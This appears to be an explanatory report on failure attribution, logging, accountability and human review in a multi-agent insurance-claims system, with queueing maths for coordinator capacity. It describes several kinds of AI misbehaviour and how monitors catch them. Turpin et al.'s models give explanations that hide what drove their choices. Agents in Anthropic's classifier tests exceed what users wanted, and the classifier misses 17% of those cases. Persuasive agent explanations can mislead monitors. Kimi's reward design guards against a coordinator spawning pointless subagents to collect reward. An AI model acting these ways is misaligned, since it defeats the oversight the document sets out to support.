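At these accuracies, an insurer can use such a tool to suggest where a reviewer should look first, but shouldn't use it to determine who was at fault. Results are more dependable when combined across many failures. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent in Magentic-One made the most decisive errors, even though they were wrong about many individual runs. If the tool attributes a third of this year's wrong payments to the pricing worker, the insurer has good reason to inspect that worker. Luo and colleagues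 caution that nobody has yet confirmed that correcting the steps their method identifies would make the tasks succeed.

### Passing on an error and introducing one

The cause of an outcome is hard to establish partly because a wrong statement may appear in many steps after the one that introduced it. Qi and colleagues note that this is a particular problem in tightly coupled systems, where an error spreads through several rounds and its origin becomes hard to trace.

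In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and this became the final answer. Tracing where the information came from would lead back to the program, even though the next agent introduced the error.

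Their method therefore checks, at selected handoffs, how the receiving agent used what it was given. It classifies each use as faithful, as introducing a new error, or as passing on or repairing an old one. Telling the model only which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Adding the handoff checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of failures where the researchers tested them. The gain is small, and the check requires a log that contains both what one agent sent and what the next agent did with it.

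### When there is no single cause

Experts often disagree about what caused a failure, even when they have the full log. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs, and their answers differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an expert counted it as an error that the agents wrote code instead of searching the web first, while another thought either approach was acceptable. The researchers argue that benchmarks with one correct answer underrate models, because a model may be marked wrong for blaming a step that a competent person would also have blamed.

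The answer also depends on how a cause is defined. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the pricing worker probably caused the wrong payment, because if the worker had rejected the estimate, the coordinator would have had no price to approve. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to a later agent if it was responsible for catching the error and missed it, because that agent could still have saved the run. Under their rule, the failure would be the coordinator's. The insurer should choose a rule before it investigates, because otherwise people will choose the one that clears their own department.

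Another problem with Zhang and colleagues' rule is that it assumes only one agent acts at a time. The claims workers run at the same time, so which error came "first" could depend on which worker finished a second earlier.

In other cases there is no error to find. Suppose the documents worker accepts a slightly blurred photograph, the pricing worker uses the top of the permitted range for a hinge, and the fraud worker gives a score just below the warning level. The coordinator receives no objection and approves the claim. All the agents have followed their instructions, but the insurer overpays. Reid and colleagues say that this kind of harm can only be attributed to the participating agents as a group. In practice, it is most useful to ask who set the three limits and whether anyone tested them together.

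### Why the coordinator's log can mislead

The coordinator's log contains the workers' reports but not the searches behind them. If the fraud worker reported just "date conflict, moderate concern", a reviewer who sees only the log may well agree with the coordinator that the problem was minor.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (*InconLens*, 2026) met regularly with five developers for six months while designing a diagnostic tool for systems with a coordinator. The developers wanted a summary first, to find the suspicious part of a run, but said they needed the original messages, inputs and outputs for detailed diagnosis. The group was small, but its need for inputs is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured when they removed them.

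The coordinator's explanation is also weak evidence because it comes from the agent under examination. If a manager asks the coordinator why it dismissed the warning, the model writes a plausible answer based on the text it has been given, and that answer may not describe what led to the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but the insurer still can't tell from the coordinator's explanation alone whether it is accurate.

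Investigators can check parts of the coordinator's explanation against other records. If the coordinator writes that it examined an estimate, but the tool log has no request to open the file containing it, the statement is false.

### An identity for every agent and a named owner

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own persistent identity, because a name for the type doesn't distinguish between copies. If thirty copies of the pricing worker share the name "pricing" and one of them has an outdated price list, the log won't show which copy set the wrong price.

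They also describe three ways in which an organisation can identify the agent and still fail to find the principal:

- Several principals share one account. The bank record shows that "claims-service" paid the garage, but the coordinator and the overnight refund program both use that account.
- One agent works for several principals, and nobody records which one it was serving on each task.
- The identity system has no link between the agent and the person accountable for it.

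The insurer can prevent all three by registering agents in the access-management system it already uses for staff, giving each its own permissions and a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. An agent should never use an employee's login, because the record would then show that the employee paid the claim.

Permissions should become narrower as work passes from one agent to the next. The coordinator may need permission to request a payment, but the pricing worker doesn't. Reid and colleagues also want a check at every privileged action, because an instruction from another agent doesn't prove authority. The payment system should therefore look up the coordinator's mandate when the request arrives and record which mandate it relied on.

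### What to record

Chen and colleagues collected their records with a layer of software between the agents and the language model. It copied every request, response and tool interaction without changing the agents. This arrangement also suits the insurer, because the agents don't write the log and so can't leave things out of it.

The table shows a possible entry for the step where the coordinator dismissed the warning. Most of the fields come from Chen and colleagues' format and Reid and colleagues' recommendations. The details are invented.

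| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and step | Claim 20417, step 14 |
| Time | 10:02:30 to 10:02:40 |
| Agent instance | coordinator-7f3a |
| Configuration | Model version 5, prompt version 12, list of available tools |
| Owner | Anna Keller, head of claims |
| Full input | Fraud report from fraud-2c81 (step 13), pricing report from pricing-90be (step 9), task instructions |
| Interpretation | "Date is probably a typing error" |
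| Files opened | None |
| Output | "Warning dismissed. Pay €1,840." |
| Tool call | Payment request, €1,840, accepted |
| Rule applied | Coordinator may dismiss fraud warnings scored below 0.5; this one scored 0.4 |
| Authority | Anna Keller approved the rule and a payment limit of €2,500 on 1 September |
| Human approval | Not required |

This entry is enough to establish both what caused the outcome and who answers for it. The coordinator dismissed the warning without opening the estimate, which it could do because the head of claims had approved a rule allowing it. A reviewer can follow the step numbers to the workers' own entries and see what the fraud worker found.

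The "interpretation" field follows a suggestion by Reid and colleagues to record what an agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. The inference recorded there is the agent's own account, so a reviewer should give it less weight than the list of files opened.

### A reconstruction drill

An insurer can test whether its records are good enough by having people use them before anything serious happens. A drill might use 20 finished claims: ten with errors that customers or auditors have already found, five with errors that the insurer planted in a test system, and five that are correct. The insurer knows what caused the planted errors, but Jin and colleagues' results suggest that they may be easier to find than natural ones, so they shouldn't make up the whole test.

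Each reviewer gets the records of a claim they did not work on and has 30 minutes, slightly more than the experts averaged on Who&When. They have to decide whether anything went wrong and, if so, identify:

1. the agent instance responsible
2. the step
3. the rule or instruction that allowed the action
4. the person who authorised it

Each correct answer earns one point. A reviewer who finds that the coordinator dismissed the warning and identifies the rule behind the dismissal, but can't find out who approved the rule, scores three out of four. Because experts often disagree about the step, the organisers should accept any answer for it that a panel listed as reasonable beforehand.

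Nobody is likely to get every step right, but the name of the person who authorised an action should be on record. Anything below 100% on the fourth item therefore points to a gap in the records that the insurer can fix.

A useful further test is to give some reviewers only the coordinator's log and others the full record of the same claims. If both groups score equally well, the log may be adequate for routine investigations. Twenty claims are too few to measure a small difference but enough to reveal a missing field.

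### What law and official guidance require

The main duties that the EU's AI Act places on deploying organisations apply to "high-risk" uses. The deployer must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. High-risk uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not car claims, so these duties probably don't apply to the insurer's system, though they would apply to a similar system that priced health policies.

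The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A deployer should check which date is in force before relying on the delay.

EU data protection law already applies to car claims. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Refusing €1,840 for a door may or may not be significant enough, but a handler reconsidering a refusal will need the workers' findings as well as the coordinator's summary.

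Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before deployment, divide responsibilities among their own staff and outside suppliers, and decide which actions need human approval.

Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government is also guidance rather than law. It goes into more technical detail, and recommends logging the whole chain of execution, giving agent instances identities, and deciding in advance who is accountable for what. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such logging.

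### Who gets the blame

Even with clear records, people could still blame the wrong party. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure that they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

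The insurer could easily create one. Suppose a claims handler has to approve every payment, and the screen shows "door damage, documents consistent, €1,840" without the fraud warning. The handler approves the payment. In the record, a qualified employee authorised the wrong payment, but the handler had no way of knowing about the date.

A coordinator can attract blame in a similar way, because it is named in the record of every failed claim. In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent, not the orchestrator, made the most decisive errors. An insurer that blamed the coordinator by default would keep rewriting the coordinator's prompt while a faulty worker stayed in service. Chen and colleagues' rule is somewhat biased in the same way, since it transfers responsibility to whichever agent should have caught the error. This is fair only if that agent had the information and time to catch it.

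Reid and colleagues propose assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owners and the people who approve actions. Someone then has to answer for the outcome even if the insurer hasn't found a single decisive agent, or none exists.

Assigning responsibility in advance can also produce a scapegoat if the named person can't change anything. The head of claims shouldn't answer for the override rule if only the software supplier can alter it. Whoever is named should therefore have the power to prevent a repeat.

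| What happened | Who answers for it | Power they need |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator dismissed a warning as its rules allowed | Head of claims | Change or remove the rule |
| A worker missed something it had instructions to check | Owner of that worker | Change its prompt, model or tools, or withdraw it |
| Every agent followed its instructions, but the result was wrong | Head of claims | Change the limits and test them together |
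| The record is missing or incomplete | Head of IT | Block agents that don't log their actions |
| A handler approved the payment without seeing the warning | Head of claims | Change what the approval screen shows |
| A handler saw the warning and approved the payment anyway | The handler | Reject the claim, or delay it to investigate |

The last row is fair only if the handler had time to read the warning. A careful review takes 180 seconds, but the coordinator can produce a recommendation every 40 seconds.

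## Placing human review where people can keep up

A coordinator makes a group of agents easier to supervise, because a manager has one plan to approve, one queue of results to check and one agent to question. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) compares common ways of arranging agents and concludes that a hierarchy makes oversight manageable, while peer-to-peer systems are harder to audit. This conclusion is an engineering judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what people who run many agents report.

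In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026), who develops Mac apps alone, writes that he used to copy information between coding agents by hand. Now a coordinator for each area of work, which he calls "my one point of contact", brings him the questions that need his decision. The agents working on one of his apps merged 662 sets of code changes in five days, about one every 11 minutes around the clock. A separate agent reviews the code, but decisions still go to Groth, who writes that he is now the bottleneck.

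### How many claims one person can review

The insurer has the same problem. Its coordinator can finish 90 claims an hour, but one person can carefully review only 20. Even if reviewers never paused, reviewing every claim would take 4.5 people (90 / 20), and one person could review at most 22% of the claims (20 / 90).

If a single reviewer has to approve everything, either the queue grows by 70 claims an hour or the reviewer speeds up to 40 seconds per claim. The reviewer is more likely to speed up, because a backlog is easier to notice than a rushed review.

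Reviewing 10% of claims means nine reviews an hour, which keeps one reviewer busy for 27 minutes, or 45% of the time. The rest isn't all waste. If claims reach the reviewer at random moments and each review takes t seconds, the average wait before a review starts is

ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) × t

where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 45% the wait is 74 seconds, but at 90% it is 13.5 minutes.

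### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. Some of the best recent data on how people handle approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file.

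Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

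The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier missed only six of the commands that testers caught, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. A claims handler whose job is to review claims may well do better than 13.6%, but one who gets 40 seconds per claim has similar reasons to stop reading.

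Many users switch approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses it. Almost half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

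The same study found that people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One reason is that complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical.

### Four places to put a reviewer

Anthropic (2026) argued in a submission to the US standards agency NIST that people should set direction, review outputs and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving every intermediate step. An insurer still has to decide which outputs a person reviews and when, and it has four main options.

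| Place for review | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | A missing fraud check, a badly chosen worker, a misunderstood goal | Anything that goes wrong while the workers carry out the plan |
| Each risky action | A large wrong payment, before the money leaves | Small wrong payments, and errors that the approval screen doesn't show |
| Exceptions only | Conflicts and odd results that a rule or model detects | Errors that no detector recognises |
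| A random sample | Any kind of error, if it is common enough | Most individual errors, including rare and expensive ones |

The first three kinds of review would probably have missed the wrong payment of €1,840, because the plan included a fraud check, the amount was within the coordinator's payment limit, and the rules let the coordinator dismiss the warning. A 10% sample would have had a one-in-ten chance of including the claim.

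### Approving the plan

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but a single decision on a plan also affects all the later steps.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied how people correct a coordinator's plan. The 13 participants all worked at one research lab and used language models daily or constantly. Each plan appeared as a diagram of subtasks, each assigned to an agent for code, mathematics, web search or common sense. Participants had to fix any errors in the plan and then correctly answer questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average.

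Each person answered four questions with basic tools, which let them comment on the whole plan or edit the diagram by hand. They answered another four with extra tools, which could rewrite a selected part or merge and split subtasks automatically. Merging and splitting with the extra tools took less mental effort than manual editing (3.9 compared with 4.4 on a seven-point scale). But participants got 64% of the answers right with the extra tools and 71% with the basic ones, a difference of four answers out of 52 in each condition, which could easily be chance. Nobody ran the original plans uncorrected, so the study can't show how much the reviewing helped.

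Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running it, and the other three ran it first to see what failed. Participants often checked intermediate results at the beginning, but later accepted answers that looked plausible. They were expert users who had described themselves as likely to verify a model's output, and their sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, much less than a claims handler's shift.

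Better models also produce fewer faulty plans for a reviewer to catch. When He and colleagues had three models of increasing ability plan the same 200 questions, the number of faulty plans fell from 51 to 28 to 5. That is good for the insurer, but a reviewer who finds an error in one plan out of forty will probably struggle to stay alert.

A participant took about eight minutes per question, including running and repairing the plan. At that pace, a reviewer could review about seven claims an hour. The insurer could instead have the head of claims approve one standard plan for door damage, which would cover thousands of claims. Individual approval could then be kept for unusual cases such as the nine-vehicle collision.

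*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a screen for this kind of approval. The coordinator turns a request into a short list of goals, and the user corrects them before any work begins. The details of which agent does what stay hidden unless the user opens them. If two results conflict, such as a flight that lands after the start of an evening show, the system flags the goals involved and pauses only the work that depends on them. The design is reasonable, but Zhou reports no user study to show that people supervise agents better with it.

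### Approving risky actions

Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching need no check because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can see and undo them later. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes a similar distinction, letting agents work freely on his own code but checking each action when the work affects other teams.

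This sorting works well for programming because little of the work is permanent. Anthropic estimated in its autonomy study that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. Nearly every insurance claim, by contrast, ends in a payment or a refusal, so the insurer also has to sort by amount. It can make some payments reversible by holding them for a day before sending them.

What the reviewer reads also matters. The Claude Code classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse. A claims handler could similarly look at the estimate and photographs before reading the coordinator's argument for paying.

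Handoffs need their own check because an instruction from the coordinator looks to a worker like an order from the user, even if the coordinator made it up. Claude Code checks the assignment when the coordinator sends it out, while it can still be compared with the user's request. It then checks the worker's actions before the result goes back.

In long tasks, it helps to review some of the work before the end. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all ten steps of a task succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and an early mistake can spoil every step after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for deciding when to ask the user to check. It compares the time a check takes with the expected time to find an error later and redo the steps that followed it.

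In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The average time was 265 seconds with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with checks at the chosen points, which 39 of the 48 people preferred. Checks at the chosen points reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

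These agents made far more mistakes than current ones, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for them. A door claim takes the agents 160 seconds, which is too short for a person to check the work partway through. In a collision claim that takes hours, a handler could confirm which vehicles and people were involved before the worker agents start pricing repairs.

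### Reviewing only the exceptions

A reviewer who sees only exceptions depends on the system that selects them. Anthropic tested its classifier for blocking dangerous agent actions on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

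This arrangement is practical because the rate of false alarms is low. The first, quicker stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions. If the insurer's detector wrongly flagged claims at that rate, it would send a reviewer nearly eight false alarms an hour, compared with about three in an eight-hour day at 0.4%.

Agreement between agents is weak evidence that a claim is correct, so relying on disagreement to detect exceptions can miss errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the documents and pricing workers misread a date in the same way, no exception appears.

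A single score can also hide a serious problem. OrchVis calculates how well a result meets its goals as

S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

where λ sets the weight of the soft conditions. Suppose a claim has four hard conditions, including that the estimate must not be older than the accident, and two soft ones, such as a fast repair and a nearby garage. With λ = 0.5, a claim that fails the date condition but meets everything else scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A valid claim with a slow repair at a distant garage scores 1.0. OrchVis also reports separately whether each goal has been achieved, and the insurer should use that kind of yes-or-no result to trigger a review.

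It should also treat as an exception any fraud warning the coordinator would otherwise dismiss, whatever the score. This change would have sent the €1,840 claim to a human reviewer.

### Checking a random sample

Sampling is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on someone guessing in advance where the errors will be. Suppose the system settles 2% of claims wrongly. A 10% sample has 72 claims in an eight-hour day, and the chance that it includes at least one wrong claim is

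1 − 0.98⁷² = 77%

Over a five-day week, with 360 claims in the sample, the chance is above 99.9%.

The insurer can use a sample to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but sampling is unlikely to catch any given mistake. If reviewers check a 10% sample and recognise 70% of the errors they see, they have a 7% chance of catching a given wrong payment. The insurer also has to correct its estimate for the errors that reviewers miss. If they find five errors in a week's sample of 360, the apparent error rate is 5 / 360 = 1.4%, but the better estimate is 5 / (360 × 0.7) = 2.0%.

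### Running the review desk

The insurer should start with the number of reviews its staff can do properly and then decide how to use them. With one reviewer, it might plan for 14 reviews an hour, which would take 42 minutes and leave 18 minutes for breaks and difficult cases. Six of the 14 could go to risky actions, three to exceptions, four to a random sample of the other claims, and one to a test claim with a known error.

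The insurer can decide which actions are risky by asking how hard each one is to undo and how much harm it could do. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security officers, also includes the question of what untrusted content an agent reads. For the insurer, every garage estimate is untrusted content, since anyone could have written it.

| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | Possible harm | Review |
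|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer for another photograph | Yes | A short delay | Random sample |
| Pay up to €2,500 | Yes, during a one-day hold | Small per claim, but large if the error repeats | Random sample and exceptions |
| Pay more than €2,500 | Only by recovering the money | A large loss | Approval every time |
| Refuse a claim | Yes, if the customer complains | An honest customer goes unpaid | Approval every time |
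| Change the coordinator's payment limit | Yes, but not the payments made meanwhile | Many wrong payments | Approval by the head of claims |

If these rules produce more than 14 reviews an hour, the insurer needs more reviewers, a narrower definition of risk or fewer claims. It shouldn't expect reviewers to read faster.

The same applies when the workload changes during the day. The highest number of claims the agents can process without overloading the reviewer is

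claims per hour = reviews per hour / share of claims that need review

Normally 14 of the 90 claims need review, and the agents can run at full speed. If a hailstorm brings in so many unusual claims that one in three needs review, the limit is 14 / (1/3) = 42 claims an hour. Ordinary code should enforce this limit by holding new claims when the review queue reaches, say, ten claims, which is half an hour's work. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the system-level failures that concern them, and this limit prevents the simplest form of that failure. Customers wait longer on the day of the storm, but that delay is acceptable for car damage.

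Finally, the insurer needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. Airport security services test this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The insurer can put test claims with known errors into the normal queue and set the payment system to block them whatever the reviewer decides. As in the reconstruction drill, some of the errors should be copies of real past mistakes. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test claims, but not which ones they are.

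One test claim an hour gives 40 results in a working week. If a reviewer catches 70% of them, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points after one week and ±7 after four. The insurer should compare results from the beginning and end of shifts, because Anthropic's testers got much worse during their sessions. If the catch rate falls sharply after two hours, shorter review sessions will probably help more than another reminder to be careful.

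The insurer should run its automatic checks on the same test claims. If a simple date comparison catches nearly every error the reviewer catches, as the classifier did in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer's time is better spent on other kinds of error.

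## Calculating how many workers one coordinator can serve

The insurer's coordinator can finish at most 90 claims an hour, however many workers it has. This limit depends on s, the seconds the coordinator needs to check and combine each result. The number of workers needed to reach the limit also depends on W, the seconds a worker needs for a subtask. In the claims system, s is 10 and W is 120.

### The throughput limit

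A coordinator that spends s seconds on each result can't deliver more than 1/s results per second. At 10 seconds per result, it can deliver at most 360 results an hour, or 90 claims with four results each.

To find how many workers reach this limit, follow one of them. It works for W seconds, hands in its result, waits s seconds for the check and then gets its next subtask. It therefore delivers one result every W + s seconds, and N workers deliver N / (W + s) results per second if they never have to queue. This equals 1/s when

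N = (W + s) / s = (120 + 10) / 10 = 13

Thirteen workers, enough for about three claims at a time, keep the coordinator busy all the time. A fourteenth would only wait.

The calculation assumes that one running copy of the coordinator handles one result at a time and that any worker can take any subtask. It also leaves out the time the coordinator spends reading and splitting the claim. If that took 20 seconds, the coordinator would spend 60 seconds on each claim and could finish only 60 an hour. The value of s may also rise as the team grows, because Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns increases faster than the number of agents.

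### Waiting times before saturation

Delays become a problem well before the coordinator reaches its limit, because results don't arrive at regular intervals. If u is the fraction of time the coordinator is busy, the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its check is

s / (1 − u)

| Claims per hour | Coordinator busy (u) | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 20 seconds |
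| 72 | 80% | 50 seconds |
| 81 | 90% | 100 seconds |
| 85.5 | 95% | 200 seconds |
| 89.1 | 99% | 1,000 seconds |

Going from 72 to 81 claims an hour increases output by an eighth and doubles the time per result.

The formula assumes that results arrive at random moments, that the coordinator checks them in order, and that check times vary widely around their average (they follow an exponential distribution). If every check took exactly 10 seconds, the average wait before a check would be half as long. The formula also assumes that results keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is, which is wrong for a small team whose workers wait for each check, because a waiting worker produces nothing.

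For a fixed team of N workers, a result spends an average of s × (1 + Q) at the coordinator, where Q is the average number of results there with N − 1 workers. Applying this formula repeatedly, starting with one worker and adding one at a time, gives 34 seconds per result for a team of 13. That team finishes only 76 claims an hour because the coordinator is sometimes idle and sometimes has several results waiting. With 20 workers, output rises to 89 claims an hour, but each result takes 82 seconds.

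### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction f of a job has to run in sequence and n processors share the rest, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / n)

This can never exceed 1/f. In the claims system, the coordinator does 10 of every 130 seconds of work, so f is 7.7% and 1/f is 13, the same number as before.

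Amdahl's law applies when the coordinator and its workers never work at the same time. If a job needs 40 seconds of coordination and 480 seconds of worker time, one worker with a coordinator takes 520 seconds. Four workers take 160 seconds, which is 3.25 times as fast, but thirteen workers are only 6.8 times as fast. The same team can finish much sooner if the coordinator checks some results while workers produce others.

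| Workers | Claims per hour if the coordinator waits for the whole batch | If it checks results as they arrive | Same, with perfectly regular arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.5 | 27 | 28 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 13 | 47 | 76 | 90 |
| 20 | 56 | 89 | 90 |

### The cost of a faster check

The simplest way to raise the limit is to check faster. If the coordinator spends 5 seconds on each result instead of 10, it can serve (120 + 5) / 5 = 25 workers and finish 180 claims an hour.

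Suppose, though, that 5% of the workers' results are wrong, and that a 10-second check catches 60% of the errors while a 5-second check catches 40%. At full speed, switching from the longer check to the shorter one would double the coordinator's output but triple the errors it misses, from 7.2 to 21.6 an hour. The human reviewer's 14 reviews an hour would cover only 8% of claims instead of 16%.

Checking and combining is probably the worst place to save time, because models seem to do it least well when they coordinate. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as coordinators of subagents on 400 tasks, including downloading files, finding the cause of computer failures and writing long survey articles. The coordinators could not use tools or do the tasks themselves. A language model then graded how well they split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results.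 The coordinators consistently scored lowest on combining, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. Stronger models have come out since, so the insurer should measure its own coordinator's catch rate.

The insurer adopted a coordinator to give unusual claims extra checks. Even with 10 seconds for a check, the coordinator dismissed a fraud warning without opening the garage's estimate. If a shorter check only confirms that every field is filled in, ordinary code can do it almost instantly, so the insurer no longer needs an agent for that part.

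### The context limit

The coordinator also has to read the workers' results. At 1,500 tokens per result and 360 results an hour, it reads 540,000 new tokens an hour. If it kept everything in one context window of 200,000 tokens, the window would be full after 133 results, or 22 minutes. A window of a million tokens would fill in less than two hours.

Total processing grows even faster, because a model normally reprocesses its whole context at every step. If a coordinator reads 133 results one at a time and keeps each in its context, it processes about 13 million tokens in total, although caching can greatly reduce the computation for repeated text.

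The insurer can avoid the problem for door claims by starting a fresh context for each claim, which then holds only 6,000 tokens of results. A nine-vehicle collision with 100 results would still need 150,000 tokens. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that many subagents returning detailed results can use up much of the main agent's context.

One remedy is for workers to send summaries of 150 tokens, which reduces the coordinator's reading to 54,000 tokens an hour. But each worker has to decide what matters before it knows what the others have found. The pricing worker may leave out the date of the estimate because it doesn't affect the price, even though the fraud worker's warning depends on it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives a similar example from code review, in which a security agent finds a flaw that affects another agent's analysis of the software's structure.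 The coordinator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on, and important details often disappear after several such handoffs.

Workers can also save the full report and send a summary with a reference to the file. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a coordinator that had to make a web page from 24 hours of video game recordings. It gave each of the 32 videos to a separate subagent, which saved its analysis as a file. The coordinator then read the 32 files and started nine more subagents to cut clips.

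References preserve the details for later investigation, but an ordinary-looking summary gives the coordinator no reason to open the file. Opening files also takes time. If the coordinator opens the file for one report in five and spends 15 extra seconds on each, s rises from 10 to 13 seconds and the limit falls from 90 claims an hour to 69. The insurer could require the coordinator to open the file whenever there is a fraud warning or two workers disagree, and use code to check that it did.

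### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts subagents and combines their findings. The lead agent usually started three to five subagents at once, and each used at least three tools in parallel. Running both in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions (figures quoted in Willison, 2025). Five subagents sharing the same work can cut the time by at most 80%, so they can't account for the whole reduction.

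A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. It used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used 4 times as many, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The lead agent saved its plan outside the context window because the system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

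The lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish before it continued, which made coordination simpler but let one slow subagent delay the rest. If the four workers on a claim take 60, 80, 100 and 240 seconds, their average is still 120 seconds, but a coordinator that waits for all of them can't start checking until 240 seconds and finishes at 280. If it checks each result on arrival, it finishes at 250 and can work on other claims between checks.

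According to Anthropic, Claude Code now starts subagents in the background by default, and the main agent keeps working instead of waiting, until it receives a notification that one has finished. Schmid's *How Agents Manage Other Agents* describes the general technique of giving the coordinator separate tools for starting a subagent and waiting for it, so that it can do other work in between. But waiting is still the default in the agent framework LangChain, whose documentation recommends it when the main agent needs the result for its next action.

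The way a system's programs communicate can also make it wait. OpenAI offers a multi-agent service in which subagents can call tools that the customer's own software runs. With ordinary web requests, that software can return results only after every active agent has finished or paused, so fast agents wait for slow ones. If the connection stays open instead, each agent can continue as soon as its own result is ready.

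### Kimi's agent swarm

Anthropic improved its lead agent mainly by rewriting the agent's instructions, while Moonshot trained a coordinator to decide when and how to divide work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found no other industrial system whose developer had publicly disclosed training the coordinator this way.

According to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot trained only the coordinator and left the subagents unchanged. A correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well, so training them all together would have made it hard to know which behaviour to reward. The coordinator's reward had three parts:

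reward = λ₁ × (subagents started) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first part discouraged the coordinator from doing everything with a single agent. The second discouraged it from starting many subagents on pointless subtasks to collect the first reward. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

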